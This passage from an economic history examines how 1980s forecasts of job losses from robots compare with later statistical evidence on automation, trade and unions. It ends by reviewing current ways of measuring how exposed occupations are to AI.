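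The figure of 812,000 also includes people at new Japanese-owned plants, most of which the UAW failed to organise, so the union's own losses were worse. White reported that its total membership fell from 1.5 million in 1979 to 1.1 million by early 1984. It was around 400,000 in the 2010s.

The job losses at General Motors suggest how little robots contributed. The World Socialist Web Site (1999), which is hostile to both the company and the union, put the losses at a quarter of a million jobs since the late 1970s. Even if General Motors had bought all 14,000 robots it planned to, at two jobs per robot they would have accounted for only 28,000 of those losses, or about a ninth. Other machinery and better-organised work also saved labour, but imports and lost sales eliminated many jobs too. The unions were right about large job losses, but their explanation was at best incomplete.

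### Two tiers

The Executive Council of the AFL-CIO, the federation to which most American unions belong, appointed a Committee on the Evolution of Work in the summer of 1982, according to Dissent's *Labor's "Vatican II"*. The committee published *The Future of Work* in August 1983, according to *Unions, Economic Power, and the State*.

The AFL-CIO committee predicted a workforce divided into two tiers, with well-paid managers, scientists and engineers at the top and people in dull, badly paid jobs at the bottom. It expected the skilled and semi-skilled jobs in between to keep dwindling. It based this mostly on shifts between industries. Steel and cars were shrinking, while the growing high-technology and service industries employed relatively few people on middling pay. The federation wanted the government to aim for full employment, pay for retraining and encourage shorter hours. Its Industrial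 Union Department followed with a book on the loss of good jobs, *The polarization of America* (Bieber 1986).

Sar Levitan and Clifford Johnson came to nearly the opposite conclusion in an earlier article with the same title as the federation's, *The future of work* (1982). They expected microprocessors to become at least four times as powerful within a decade, but did not expect a revolutionary loss of employment.

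Neal Rosenthal, who ran the Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational forecasts, tested the two-tier claim on data for 1973 to 1982. He ranked 416 occupations by their typical weekly pay in 1982, divided them into three groups with the same number of occupations, and counted the full-time workers in each group. If the workforce was splitting in two, the middle group's share of workers should have fallen and the shares of the other two should have risen.

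| Occupations by 1982 pay | Share of workers, 1973 | Share of workers, 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Top third | 26.3% | 29.0% |
| Middle third | 34.0% | 33.4% |
| Bottom third | 39.6% | 37.6% |

The middle shrank slightly, and the bottom shrank more. Including part-time workers did not change the pattern. Rosenthal also calculated that total employment in 1983 would have been only 0.5 per cent higher if cars, steel and foundries had kept all the jobs they had lost since 1973. Over the same years, textile, clothing and leather firms lost about 600,000 jobs. Clothing workers earned $5.37 an hour in 1983, compared with $12.10 for car workers, so the country was losing badly paid factory jobs as well as well-paid ones.

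Rosenthal's method missed pay differences within an occupation because it treated everyone in it as if they earned its typical wage. If the number of managers doubled but most of the new ones ran fast-food restaurants, the top group would grow even though many of the people in it were not well paid. McMahon and Tschetter (1986), in *The declining middle class*, found something like this in the same period. Employment had shifted towards better-paid occupations, but those occupations had come to include more low-paid positions. *Declining middle class thesis*, another Bureau article, examined families instead of jobs in 1988 and found that the middle was shrinking, but that most of the families that left it had moved up.

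The AFL-CIO's forecast looked much better twenty years later. In a 2015 article on why so many jobs remain, Autor defines the middle as sales, office, production, repair, machine-operating and labouring jobs. These fell from 60 per cent of American employment in 1979 to 49 per cent in 2007 and 46 per cent in 2012. Economists call this job polarization, meaning that the middle shrinks while the top and bottom grow. In the 1980s, however, employment moved mainly from lower-paid to higher-paid occupations, and low-paid service work did not clearly increase its share of employment until the 1990s. Over the whole period, more of the lost share went to managers, professionals and technicians than to cleaners, guards and care workers.

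The AFL-CIO correctly predicted that middle-wage jobs would decline, but it expected low-wage jobs to grow about fifteen years before they did. It was less accurate about who would be affected. Factory jobs disappeared, but so did a great deal of typing, filing and bookkeeping work in offices where unions had few members.

#### How much was technology?

The argument for blaming computers is that they are good at following fixed rules, and middle-paid jobs such as bookkeeping and machine operation involve a lot of such work. Lower-paid jobs such as cleaning hotel rooms and higher-paid jobs such as managing hotels involve less of it. The same pattern appeared in most of western Europe, where unions and minimum wages were very different, so American politics cannot be the whole explanation.

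Sceptics reply that some middle-paid occupations had been losing ground since the 1950s, long before most offices had a computer. They also point out that low-paid service jobs grew quickly in the 2000s without much increase in pay, although strong demand for these workers should have raised their pay. Much of the growth in wage inequality came from widening gaps between people in the same occupation, which a theory about occupations does not explain.

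Weaker unions are another possible cause of the fall in the share of middle-class workers. The Center for American Progress (2016), a left-leaning think tank, attributed 35 per cent of the fall to declining union coverage. Its estimate rose to almost half when it included the remaining unions' smaller equalising effect.

Subtracting these percentages from 100 does not give technology's share, because the causes overlap. When a unionised car plant automates and cuts 500 jobs, union coverage falls, and the calculation attributes the effect to unions. When a union is too weak to stop a company from moving its work elsewhere, the result may appear in a study of machinery or trade. The dispute is partly about which step to call the cause, and better statistics will not settle that.

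### Who got the money

Unions generally predicted that owners would take most of the gains from automation. Emspak observed that an average family of four in Boston earned about as much as in 1967, even though the country's capacity to produce had grown tremendously. The usual test of the unions' prediction is labour's share of income, the part paid to employees as wages, salaries and benefits rather than to owners as profit, interest or rent.

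For almost twenty years, the evidence went against the claim. Labour's share of income in American non-farm businesses stayed between about 60 and 65 per cent from the late 1940s to 2000. It then fell to around 57 per cent in the early 2010s and has not recovered. In manufacturing, the sector the unions were concerned with, the fall began earlier and was much larger, from just over 60 per cent in the late 1960s to about 41 per cent in 2012.

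Labour's steady share of national income included chief executives' salaries, so it did not mean that ordinary workers were doing well. Car workers' real hourly pay was only 1.3 per cent higher in 1999 than in 1978, according to the World Socialist Web Site, while output per hour in American business rose by more than a third over roughly the same period. Average real pay for production workers across the economy fell, so car workers still did better than most. They also started from a high level. By Rosenthal's figures, their hourly pay was 39 per cent above the national average in 1973 and 51 per cent above it in 1983.

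The car companies' owners didn't necessarily get the difference, because competition can pass the gains to customers as better or cheaper cars. General Motors lost more than $20 billion in 1992, and its shareholders lost nearly everything when it went bankrupt in 2009. The unions tended to describe bargaining as a contest between workers and owners, but in the car industry competition from Toyota was hurting both.

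Technology's part in the national decline is also uncertain. In a study of 19 countries, Autor and Salomons found that automation had not reduced total employment but had reduced labour's share of income. Industries that became more productive paid a smaller part of their income to workers, and other industries did not make up for it. This is the best support for the unions' claim, but they could not explain why the share fell faster in the 2000s. Other economists blame imports, weaker unions or the growth of very profitable companies that need few workers. About a third of the recorded fall up to the early 2010s comes from the way statisticians divide the income of self-employed people between labour and capital.

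### Did unions have an interest in alarm?

Unions live on members' dues, so they had good reason to exaggerate job losses. This is a fair objection to the forecast by the Machinists, who described a general disaster without giving a number. It is a weaker objection to the UAW's forecast that it would lose 20 per cent of its car industry members by 1990, because estimates from outside the unions were as high or higher. Chase Econometrics, a commercial forecaster, thought automation would let the car makers build the same number of cars with 20 per cent fewer workers. Time's *The New Economy* reported in May 1983 that a company with 256,600 American employees in 1978, a figure that matches Ford's, could keep only half of them if it was to be as efficient as the Japanese.

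Local leaders often had a reason to sound calm about automation, because General Motors made its plants compete for work and a plant with a reputation for trouble could lose its next model. "I don't want to give GM the impression we're against robots," Al Christner, the president of a UAW local in Flint, told White. Donald Ephlin, who ran the union's General Motors department, said the union favoured new technology. Mike Westfall, a truck driver at a Chevrolet plant, spent years warning fellow members about automation through a newsletter and brochures from robot companies. The union's leaders mostly ignored him, and even he did not think anyone could stop automation.

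Unions took the same attitude in their contracts. *The Impacts of Robotics* (Ayres, 1981) reviewed representative contracts from four unions, including the UAW, the Machinists and the IUE. All four contracts required employers to give notice of new technology, and three provided for retraining. None banned robots, and the electricians' contract left control of new technology entirely to management.

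The UAW had also negotiated 26 extra paid days off over three years for each member who worked for a car manufacturer, to spread the work among more people. That is almost nine days a year, or about 3.5 per cent of working time. If the companies had hired enough people to cover those days for about 680,000 members, they would have created some 24,000 jobs. By the industry's own rule of thumb, all the robots in the country had eliminated fewer than 10,000 jobs. But in 1982, when the car makers were in deep trouble, the union gave up the extra days at General Motors and Ford, along with the annual pay rise that was supposed to reflect productivity.

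### The jobs banks

The UAW asked for job security in its next round of bargaining. Assembly reports that in 1984 the union agreed to let the car makers bring in labour-saving machinery in return for "jobs banks". A worker who lost a job to automation kept their pay and benefits until the company found them another post. Meanwhile, the worker could retrain, do community service or, in some cases, sit around the factory. The companies expected to grow and to need these workers again soon.

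General Motors limited its commitment to $1 billion over six years. If a worker cost about $45,000 a year in pay and benefits, the money would support some 3,700 people at a time, around 1 per cent of the workers the contract covered. This was reasonable insurance against robots, given how few jobs they eliminated. The original agreement also covered work the company moved to outside suppliers, but not layoffs caused by poor sales.

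Poor sales turned out to be the main threat to jobs. General Motors' share of the American market fell from about 44 per cent in 1984 to 22 per cent in 2008. Later contracts greatly broadened the protection, and from 1990 they limited the length of layoffs even when demand was weak. Workers from closed plants therefore ended up in a scheme the union and the companies had designed for people displaced by machines. By 2005 about 12,000 people were in the jobs banks at the three car makers and Delphi, the parts company General Motors had spun off.

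The banks did protect those people's incomes, as the union had promised. They also turned wages into a fixed cost, which gave car makers a reason to keep building cars even if they had to sell them at a discount. The car makers increasingly paid people to leave instead, and about 35,000 General Motors workers accepted buyouts or early retirement in 2006. None of this saved the jobs, because a union contract could not maintain demand for General Motors cars.

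When the car makers asked Congress for emergency loans in late 2008, paying people not to work was very hard to defend. In December the UAW offered to suspend the jobs banks, and the government's loan terms called for an end to such payments. The companies closed the banks in early 2009.

The union has since returned to older demands. The Miami Herald's *Automakers and workers face existential fight over robots, future* describes the union's 2026 convention, where its president, Shawn Fain, warned members about artificial intelligence and humanoid robots. Civic Media (2026) reported that Fain wants a 32-hour week with no loss of pay and a say for workers in how companies use AI in factories. Winpisinger asked Congress for much the same things in 1981. Cutting the week from 40 hours to 32 at the same pay raises the cost of each hour by 25 per cent, so output per hour would have to rise by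 the same amount to keep the labour cost of a car unchanged.

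## Statistical studies of what happened to factory jobs

Unions and forecasters in the 1980s could only guess how many factory jobs robots would eliminate. Economists have since estimated the number by comparing regions whose industries bought many robots with those whose industries bought few. By the best-known American estimate, robots eliminated about 400,000 jobs between the early 1990s and 2007. Chinese imports, which the 1980s assessments had not allowed for, eliminated considerably more over a similar period.

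### Factory jobs since 1979

American manufacturing employment peaked at 19.6 million in June 1979, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It fell in each of the next five recessions and never fully recovered from any of them. The table gives annual averages from the Economic Policy Institute's *Total U.S. manufacturing employment, 1970–2013* and the August 2026 count from Manufacturing Dive (2026). The output column shows approximate values of the Federal Reserve's index of factory production.

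| Year | Manufacturing jobs | All non-farm jobs | Manufacturing's share | Factory output (2000 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 19.4 million | 90 million | 22% | About 50 |
| 1990 | 17.7 million | 110 million | 16% | About 65 |
| 2000 | 17.3 million | 132 million | 13% | 100 |
| 2010 | 11.5 million | 130 million | 9% | Just under 100 |
| August 2026 | 12.6 million | About 159 million | 8% | A little over 100 |

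The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since moved publishing and some other industries out of manufacturing, so its figures for earlier years are now more than a million jobs lower than those the forecasters used.

Manufacturing lost 2.1 million jobs in the 21 years to 2000 and another 5.8 million in the next ten, almost six times as many per year. The financial crisis explains only part of the later fall, since 3.4 million of those jobs had disappeared by 2007. Manufacturing's share of employment declined more steadily. RealClearPolicy's *New Perspectives on the Decline of US Manufacturing Jobs* (2018) reports that the share had been falling since 1948, when it was 32 per cent, mostly because other kinds of work were growing.

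Manufacturers added 13,000 jobs in November 2026 while total employment fell by 6,000, according to *November Jobs Report* (Smith 2026). But *A Manufacturing Employment Recovery?* (Chinn 2026) found that the number of production workers had hardly recovered. Figures from the payroll company ADP showed almost no growth in factory jobs over the previous eight months.

A sudden wave of automation is a poor explanation for the collapse in factory jobs after 2000, because it should have made productivity grow faster. The table shows that output per worker rose by roughly 4 per cent a year both before and after 2000. Output itself grew by more than 3 per cent a year before 2000, almost enough to keep employment steady. It then stopped growing, and the same rise in productivity eliminated a third of the jobs.

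Manufacturing output recovered after 2010. Hernandez (2018), in *The fall of employment in the manufacturing sector*, put it at least 5 per cent above its 2000 level. But the official figures overstate how well most factories did, because statisticians count a faster computer as more output. Susan Houseman, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, argued in 2018 that the computer industry accounted for much of manufacturing's apparent growth since the late 1970s. Productivity in a typical foundry or furniture factory grew much more slowly, so automation there probably saved less labour than the national figures suggest. Some of the measured productivity gain also came from imports, which closed the least efficient factories and so raised the average.

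### Estimating robots region by region

National totals cannot show how many jobs would have disappeared without robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most people both live and work. Nobody had counted the robots in each zone, so they inferred the number from the industries there:

exposure to robots = the sum, over all industries, of (the industry's share of local jobs) × (robots the industry added per thousand workers)

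Suppose car makers add 20 robots per thousand workers and food companies add 2. A town with 20 per cent of its jobs in car making and 10 per cent in food has an exposure of 4.2. A town with no car plants and 30 per cent of its jobs in food has an exposure of 0.6. If employment then falls further in the car town, and nothing else explains the difference, robots probably caused it.

Ayres and Miller's survey measured how much work robots could do, while Acemoglu and Restrepo's measure of exposure depends on how many robots industries actually bought. They subtracted the robots an industry would have needed to keep pace with growth in its output, because a factory that doubles both its production and its robots has not necessarily given robots a larger share of the work.

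Other factors usually explain part of the difference. An American car company might buy robots because its union has won a large pay rise, or a recession in Detroit might reduce both employment and robot purchases. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used the number of robots that each industry added in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden between 1993 and 2007 to predict American purchases. A recession in Detroit does not drive robot purchases in Sweden, so if the same industry automates in all these countries, the likely reason is that robots have become better at its work.

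They used local industry shares from 1970, before robots could have changed them. They also found that the most exposed regions had not already been doing worse between 1970 and 1990, after allowing for differences such as the size of the local manufacturing sector. Companies that install and program robots were more common in regions with high exposure, which suggests that robots were in fact used more there.

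### About 400,000 jobs

One additional robot per thousand workers reduced a region's employment rate by 0.39 percentage points, or about six jobs per robot, and its hourly wages by 0.77 per cent, compared with a region that had no exposure to robots.

Only about a third of the six jobs lost per robot were in manufacturing. Most of the rest were in construction, shops and personal services, whose customers had less money to spend. That implies each robot eliminated about two factory jobs, which matches Hunt and Hunt's ratio. The match is partly luck, since a statistical comparison between regions doesn't measure how many people a robot replaces on two shifts. Still, the agreement makes a very large error in Hunt and Hunt's ratio less likely.

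The national effect was smaller than the local effect because people elsewhere gained from cheaper goods and higher profits. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one robot per thousand workers reduced the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent, or about $170 a year for someone earning $40,000. American employers added roughly one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, or 120,000 in total. At 3.3 jobs lost per robot, these robots eliminated about 400,000 jobs.

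The national estimate is less certain than the regional one because comparing regions cannot reveal a benefit that all of them share. Acemoglu and Restrepo had to calculate that benefit with a model. They assumed, for example, that robots cut costs by 30 per cent and that each robot did the work of three people in the tasks it took over. Their preferred national estimate in the first version of the study (Acemoglu and Restrepo 2017) was 0.34 percentage points, or 5.6 jobs per robot. The regional estimate barely changed between the two versions, but the national one fell by about 40 per cent.

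The estimates also depend on the years studied. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended their study to 2014, the number of added robots rose from 120,000 to 180,000, but the estimated national job loss rose only from 400,000 to 420,000. The estimated effect on wages grew. They suggested that some of the lost employment may have returned as wages in the affected regions continued to adjust.

These losses are substantial, but robots were not the main reason factory jobs disappeared. Manufacturing employment fell by 2.9 million between 1993 and 2007. At two factory jobs lost per robot, 120,000 robots account for 240,000, or about 8 per cent of the decline.

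Acemoglu and Restrepo also projected future effects on employment, using a robot forecast from the Boston Consulting Group. In its more aggressive scenario, the world's stock of robots would quadruple in the decade to 2025, and the United States would add 5.25 robots per thousand workers. They calculated that this would lower the employment rate by one percentage point. The number of robots was again the weakest part of the forecast. By their own conversion, the scenario required more than 600,000 additional American robots, but the latest count of all robots in American factories is under 400,000.

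### Germany and sixteen other countries

*Robots at Work*, by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, compared industries in 17 developed countries between 1993 and 2007. It estimated that robots raised annual labour productivity growth by about 0.36 percentage points. It found no significant effect on total hours worked, but low-skilled workers' share of those hours fell.

Graetz and Michaels also devised a measure much like Ayres and Miller's. They took a list of American occupations from 1980, identified those whose work robots could later do, and calculated what share of each industry's hours those occupations had accounted for. Industries with a larger share tended to buy more robots, so exposure estimates can help predict which industries will adopt them.

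The best direct comparison with the American study is *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, in which Wolfgang Dauth and three co-authors examined German regions from 1994 to 2014. By 2014, Germany had over four times as many robots per worker as the United States. In an earlier 2017 version, Dauth and colleagues estimated that each robot had eliminated about two manufacturing jobs, or 275,000 in total. But total local employment did not fall, because business services added enough jobs to offset the loss.

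It is not clear why the two countries differed. German manufacturers were exporting successfully during much of the period, so their regions had money to spend on services. German companies also kept most of their workers and often moved them to other tasks, while American employers generally find it easier to dismiss people. All three studies used the same source for robot numbers, so differences in counting probably do not explain the disagreement.

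Graetz and Michaels's results also contradict the American ones less than they seem to. A study of industries can show that a car factory kept its workers' hours steady, but only a study of regions would also include the closure of a restaurant in a neighbouring town.

### What the comparisons cannot separate

The car industry owned 38 per cent of the robots in Acemoglu and Restrepo's study, so anything else that hurt car towns could look like an effect of robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo found similar results when they separated cars from other industries and when they left out Detroit. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) applied the same regional method to disability benefits and faced the same problem. Its estimates held up in several checks, including one that allowed for changes in each region's share of car jobs. This gives the method some support but does not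 replicate the jobs result.

Toyota's production methods are harder to rule out. They spread through the car industry and its suppliers during the same years as robots, in Europe as well as America. NUMMI had shown that these methods could save a third of the labour in an assembly plant with little new technology. If the industries that bought robots also adopted Toyota's methods, the European figures would not separate the two effects. Excluding car makers helps, but other metalworking companies also copied Toyota.

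Having 722 regions also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because their exposure comes from only 19 industries. Two car towns in different states are almost the same observation, so a researcher who treats them as independent will be too confident in the results. *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science* (2026) re-examined a political study that used this kind of method and found that its result did not hold up after the proper statistical corrections. Acemoglu and Restrepo had already applied one such correction to their own estimates, and it made no systematic difference.

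None of these studies can test the forecasts for 1990 directly. The robot counts by industry begin in 1993, when the United States still had few robots. They also leave out numerically controlled machine tools, design software and machines built for a single job. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no similar harm from computers or from investment in general, but they acknowledged in 2017 that other technologies may have arrived together with robots. An estimate for robots alone is therefore little evidence of whether OTA, which studied all these technologies together, was right.

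### Imports from China

In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied Chinese imports in much the same way. They estimated how strongly each commuting zone's industries competed with Chinese goods, and used China's sales to other rich countries to predict its sales to the United States. They concluded that Chinese competition explained about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007.

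In Acemoglu and Restrepo's data, the growth in Chinese imports lowered the employment rate by about one percentage point, 2.5 times the effect of the growth in robots. Both figures come from comparing more affected regions with less affected ones, so neither includes benefits that the whole country shared, such as cheaper clothes or cars.

*Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Brendan Price, 2016) estimated that Chinese competition eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, including jobs at suppliers. That is five or six times Acemoglu and Restrepo's total for robots, though the two figures cover different years and the import estimate does not subtract the same benefits.

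Imports and robots mostly affected different industries. The manufacturing industries that added the most robots tended to face less new competition from China. Car makers bought robots, while furniture and clothing companies bought few and lost much of their business to imports. This makes it easier to separate the effects of robots and imports, but not in every factory. A company may buy robots because imports have forced it to cut costs, and the robots may save the jobs that remain. Statistics can't separate the jobs lost to trade from those lost to technology in such a factory, because the company would not have bought the robots without the competition from imports.

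### Why the assessments underrated trade

Forecasters in the 1980s knew that imports affected factory jobs. In 1984, OTA named imports as one of the influences on manufacturing employment, but it treated trade as background because Congress had asked about automation.

The forecasters also wrongly focused on competition from Japan, whose factories had more robots and better methods. Chinese factories competed mainly with low wages, often in industries such as clothing, where robots were of little use because a robot in 1990 could not sew a shirt.

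This would have been very difficult to predict in 1984. The United States bought only $3.9 billion of goods from China in 1985, about 1 per cent of its imports. In 2007 it bought $321 billion. China did not join the World Trade Organization until the end of 2001.

Neglecting exchange rates is a better reason to criticise the forecasters, because the problem was already visible. The dollar rose by roughly half against other major currencies between 1980 and early 1985, which made American goods more expensive abroad and imports cheaper at home. William Branson and James Love estimated in 1986 that this had eliminated about a million manufacturing jobs, whereas Hunt and Hunt's highest forecast of jobs lost to robots over the whole decade was 200,000.

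Forecasters who gave separate results for fast and slow economic growth could also have given them for a strong and a weak dollar, even though nobody could have known that the dollar would peak in February 1985 and then fall steeply. Congress would have learned from those results that the exchange rate was likely to matter far more than the number of robots.

### Mass unemployment

Most careful assessments correctly expected that automation would not cause mass unemployment. Since 1979, the United States has lost almost seven million manufacturing jobs but gained nearly 70 million jobs overall. Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, the same as the average for 2000.

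The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, so it can make the loss of factory jobs seem less harmful than it was. Hernandez reported that this loss had probably contributed to the fall in the share of people aged 21 to 55 who had a job or were looking for one. Acemoglu and Restrepo measured the employment rate, which counts these people as not working. Their national estimate, a fall of 0.2 percentage points, is far from mass unemployment but is a real loss. The National Academies panel had expected new demand to create at least as many jobs as technology eliminated, and in this case it apparently did not.

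Other influences affected employment much more than robots did. The financial crisis lowered the employment rate by about four percentage points between 2007 and 2010. A forecast that robots would not cause mass unemployment could therefore be right even in a year when millions of people were out of work for other reasons.

### Harm in particular regions

OTA, like Ayres and Miller, warned that some regions would suffer much more than the country as a whole. The statistical evidence strongly supports this warning. Between 1993 and 2007, Acemoglu and Restrepo's measure of exposure rose by only 0.27 to 0.67 robots per thousand workers in many parts of the country, but by 5 to 10 in some parts of the industrial Midwest and Texas. They estimate that this lowered the employment rate by 2 to 4.5 percentage points in the worst-affected places and by a few tenths of a point in the others.

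The most exposed regions included Detroit, Lansing and Saginaw in Michigan, and Lorain and Defiance in Ohio. In 1981, Ayres and Miller had named both states among those at greatest risk. The estimated losses were also concentrated among the workers they had worried about, such as machinists, assemblers and welders. Men lost more than women, and women's losses were mostly outside manufacturing. No group gained, not even people with postgraduate degrees.

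The 1980s assessments focused mainly on job losses in metalworking regions, but much of the job loss from Chinese imports occurred elsewhere. Many furniture and textile towns in the South lost their main employers. Ayres and Miller had expected the South to gain jobs as the Midwest lost them. The South did gain jobs overall, but growth in Atlanta did not necessarily help an unemployed furniture worker in a small Virginia town.

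Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that few people moved away from places that lost their industries, though economists had generally expected them to move and the harm to fade. In a later study, from 2021, the three found that employment in the regions most exposed to Chinese imports was still depressed in 2019, almost a decade after the surge in imports had levelled off. A region can therefore suffer for a long time from a change that is barely visible in national figures.

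### Turnover and layoffs

Hunt and Hunt thought ordinary departures would absorb most of the job losses from robots. This seems to have been roughly right where robots arrived gradually. Dauth and colleagues followed individual German workers and found that those in industries with many new robots were no more likely than other workers to lose their jobs. Factory workforces shrank because factories hired fewer young people. Emspak's count at General Electric had shown the same thing on a small scale.

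This protects existing workers but harms people who would have liked a factory job and never got one, and who do not appear in any count of layoffs. Some existing workers lose out as well. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen studied Dutch employees between 2009 and 2020 in *Robots and Workers* (2025). In a 2023 version of the paper, they found that blue-collar workers whose tasks robots could do earned less and were less likely to be employed after their companies adopted robots, while other workers at those companies gained.

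Turnover offers much less protection when a factory closes, because long-serving workers who had no intention of leaving lose their jobs too.

In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan measured how much workers lost in earnings after losing their jobs. They used Pennsylvania's records of individual earnings to study people who had worked for the same employer for at least six years and left between 1980 and 1986. They concentrated on companies that had shrunk by at least 30 per cent, where most departures were probably layoffs, and compared these workers' earnings with those of similar people who had kept their jobs.

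The displaced workers' earnings began to fall about three years before they lost their jobs, probably because their employers were already cutting hours. Earnings dropped sharply when the job ended and recovered only partly. Six years later, these workers were still earning about 25 per cent less than they would have been expected to earn. The losses were large for men and women, for older and younger workers, and even for people who found work at similar companies. They were larger where the local economy was weak.

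These workers lost their jobs while the forecasters were writing, and many had worked in the industries the forecasters studied. Few of them lost their jobs to robots. Pennsylvania's steel industry was shrinking because of recession, imports and weak demand, and the study did not examine the cause of each layoff. Hunt and Hunt were therefore probably right that turnover could absorb the displacement from robots, but this did little to help steelworkers whose mills had closed.

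The estimate of 25 per cent may also be too low. Jacobson and his co-authors could not distinguish people who had stopped working from people who had moved to another state, so they included only those who earned something in Pennsylvania every year, which left anyone who never worked again out of the average.

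## Present-day forecasts of AI's effect on work

Economists needed decades of records to estimate what robots had done to employment. Forecasters of artificial intelligence's effects can't wait that long, so they have gone back to the methods of the 1980s: estimates of how much work the technology could do, models of the whole economy, and panels of experts. The new studies treat cost and adoption much more carefully than the old ones. But several rely on assumptions about AI's abilities that AI surpassed within a year or two, whereas forecasters of robots mostly expected the technology to improve faster than it did.

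### Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation within a decade or two. Like Ayres and Miller, they asked people who knew the technology what it could do. *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) retraces how they reached their estimate. At a workshop, Frey and Osborne and a group of machine-learning experts read descriptions of 70 occupations and marked 37 as fully automatable. Frey and Osborne then fitted a statistical model that predicted these marks from nine characteristics of each job, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. They used the model to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations, and counted every worker in an occupation at 0.7 or above as being at high risk.

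Coelli and Borland compared Frey and Osborne's probabilities with changes in employment between 2013 and 2018. They asked whether high-risk occupations had done worse than others, but did not expect an exact match, because Frey and Osborne had estimated only what machines could replace. Once they allowed for how routine and how manual each occupation was, the probabilities did not improve a forecast of employment. Five years is a short test of a claim about the next ten or twenty, but the simpler measure that economists already had worked as well over that period.

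A more popular objection is that employment kept growing. Forked Lightning's *To predict the future of work with AI, study the past* notes that the United States had 22 million more jobs eleven years after the estimate. This shows that 47 per cent would have been a bad forecast of job losses, but Frey and Osborne had said that they were not forecasting job losses.

Some of the criticism now looks weaker than the estimate itself. Coelli and Borland questioned how experts could mark accountants and auditors as automatable, since the work involves interpreting information, which people in 2019 usually considered beyond AI. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, describes an OpenAI test using assignments from 44 occupations that took professionals seven hours each on average. On a sample of 220 assignments, expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, as good as or better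 than a professional's 83 per cent of the time. Frey and Osborne were also too cautious in places. They treated originality and knowledge of the fine arts as barriers to automation, but within ten years anyone could get a computer to write a story or produce a picture.

### From jobs to tasks

Most researchers now start from a 2023 estimate by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to rate individual tasks instead of whole occupations. They counted a task as exposed if AI could halve the time it took without lowering the quality. A task scored 1 if a language model could do this alone, 0.5 if the model would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. Rating tasks avoids the Carnegie-Mellon survey's confusion between automating half the welders' jobs and automating half of each welder's daily work.

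These ratings still describe what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, combined them with records of what people were using Claude for. A task counts towards its measure of "observed exposure" only if Eloundou and colleagues had rated it feasible and people use Claude for it often enough at work. Tasks that users hand over completely get full weight, and tasks they do with Claude get half. If a clerk spends 40 per cent of the week on a task that users hand over completely and 20 per cent on one they do with Claude, the clerk's job scores 50 per cent.

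According to the 2023 ratings, language models could speed up 94 per cent of the work in computing and mathematical occupations, but Claude's observed use covered only 33 per cent. Programmers had the highest observed coverage of any occupation, at 75 per cent. Thirty per cent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had zero coverage.

Counting actual use corrects the most serious omission in the Carnegie-Mellon survey, which had no question about whether firms planned to buy robots. But it brings back the sampling problem, because Claude's users are not typical workers, just as 16 members of a robot trade association were not typical firms. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) cites survey data in which the top 5 per cent of tasks make up 19 per cent of generative AI use, compared with 57 per cent in chatbot data. The correlation between the two kinds of measure is below 0.4, so switching from one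 to the other could produce quite a different list of exposed occupations. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) points out that records of use can also severely understate what AI can do in industries that are slow to adopt it.

Observed exposure can also underestimate AI in a way that no 1980s study did. A task that GPT-4 rated infeasible in 2023 scores zero however many people now use Claude for it. Such tasks made up only 3 per cent of Claude's use in the reports Anthropic drew on, but the share should grow as newer models become able to do more of what GPT-4 rated infeasible.

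### One weight and 69 million workers

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, rated the tasks again in November 2026. They had seven openly available models rate all 18,796 tasks in the government's database of occupations, assuming a current AI system that can browse the web and use office software. They also gave the models news reports, research abstracts and facts about each workplace. The models had to break every task into parts and base the rating on whatever took up most of the time, so that a little paperwork would not make a physical job look exposed.

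In a version where Mouchel and colleagues also fitted the ratings to records of Claude's use, the scores for some occupations changed a great deal. The score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and that for general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86.

The total number of exposed workers depended mostly on how much credit Eloundou and colleagues gave to tasks that would need extra software. They gave these tasks half credit, and no evidence can show whether half is right. The table shows the number of American workers, in millions, in occupations that score above 0.5 at different levels of credit.

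| Credit for tasks that need extra software | GPT-4's ratings, 2023 | New ratings, 2026 | New ratings fitted to Claude's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The range in the first column is so wide partly because of the cut-off at 0.5. Suppose a language model can speed up 30 per cent of an occupation's work by itself and another 50 per cent with extra software. The occupation scores 0.30, 0.55 or 0.80, depending on whether the work that needs extra software gets no credit, half credit or full credit. All of its workers count as exposed at the two higher scores, and none do at 0.30.

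Ayres and Miller faced the same choice with Level I robots, which were already on sale, and Level II robots, which were not. They published both totals, one million jobs and three million, so readers could see how much of the larger estimate depended on machines that did not exist yet. Giving half credit to the additional two million jobs would have produced a single figure of two million and hidden that dependence.

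The new ratings may also be too low. Mouchel and colleagues used fairly small models so that other researchers could repeat the work, and small models may underestimate what the best ones can do. In the fitted version, 304 of the 1,288 tasks for which people were already using Claude scored low enough to count as unexposed. Mouchel and colleagues reply that people may use AI for a small part of a task without halving the time it takes, which is probably true of many of the 304.

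None of these measures includes the price of the AI or the software around it, a shortcoming they share with the 1981 survey.

### The robot question again

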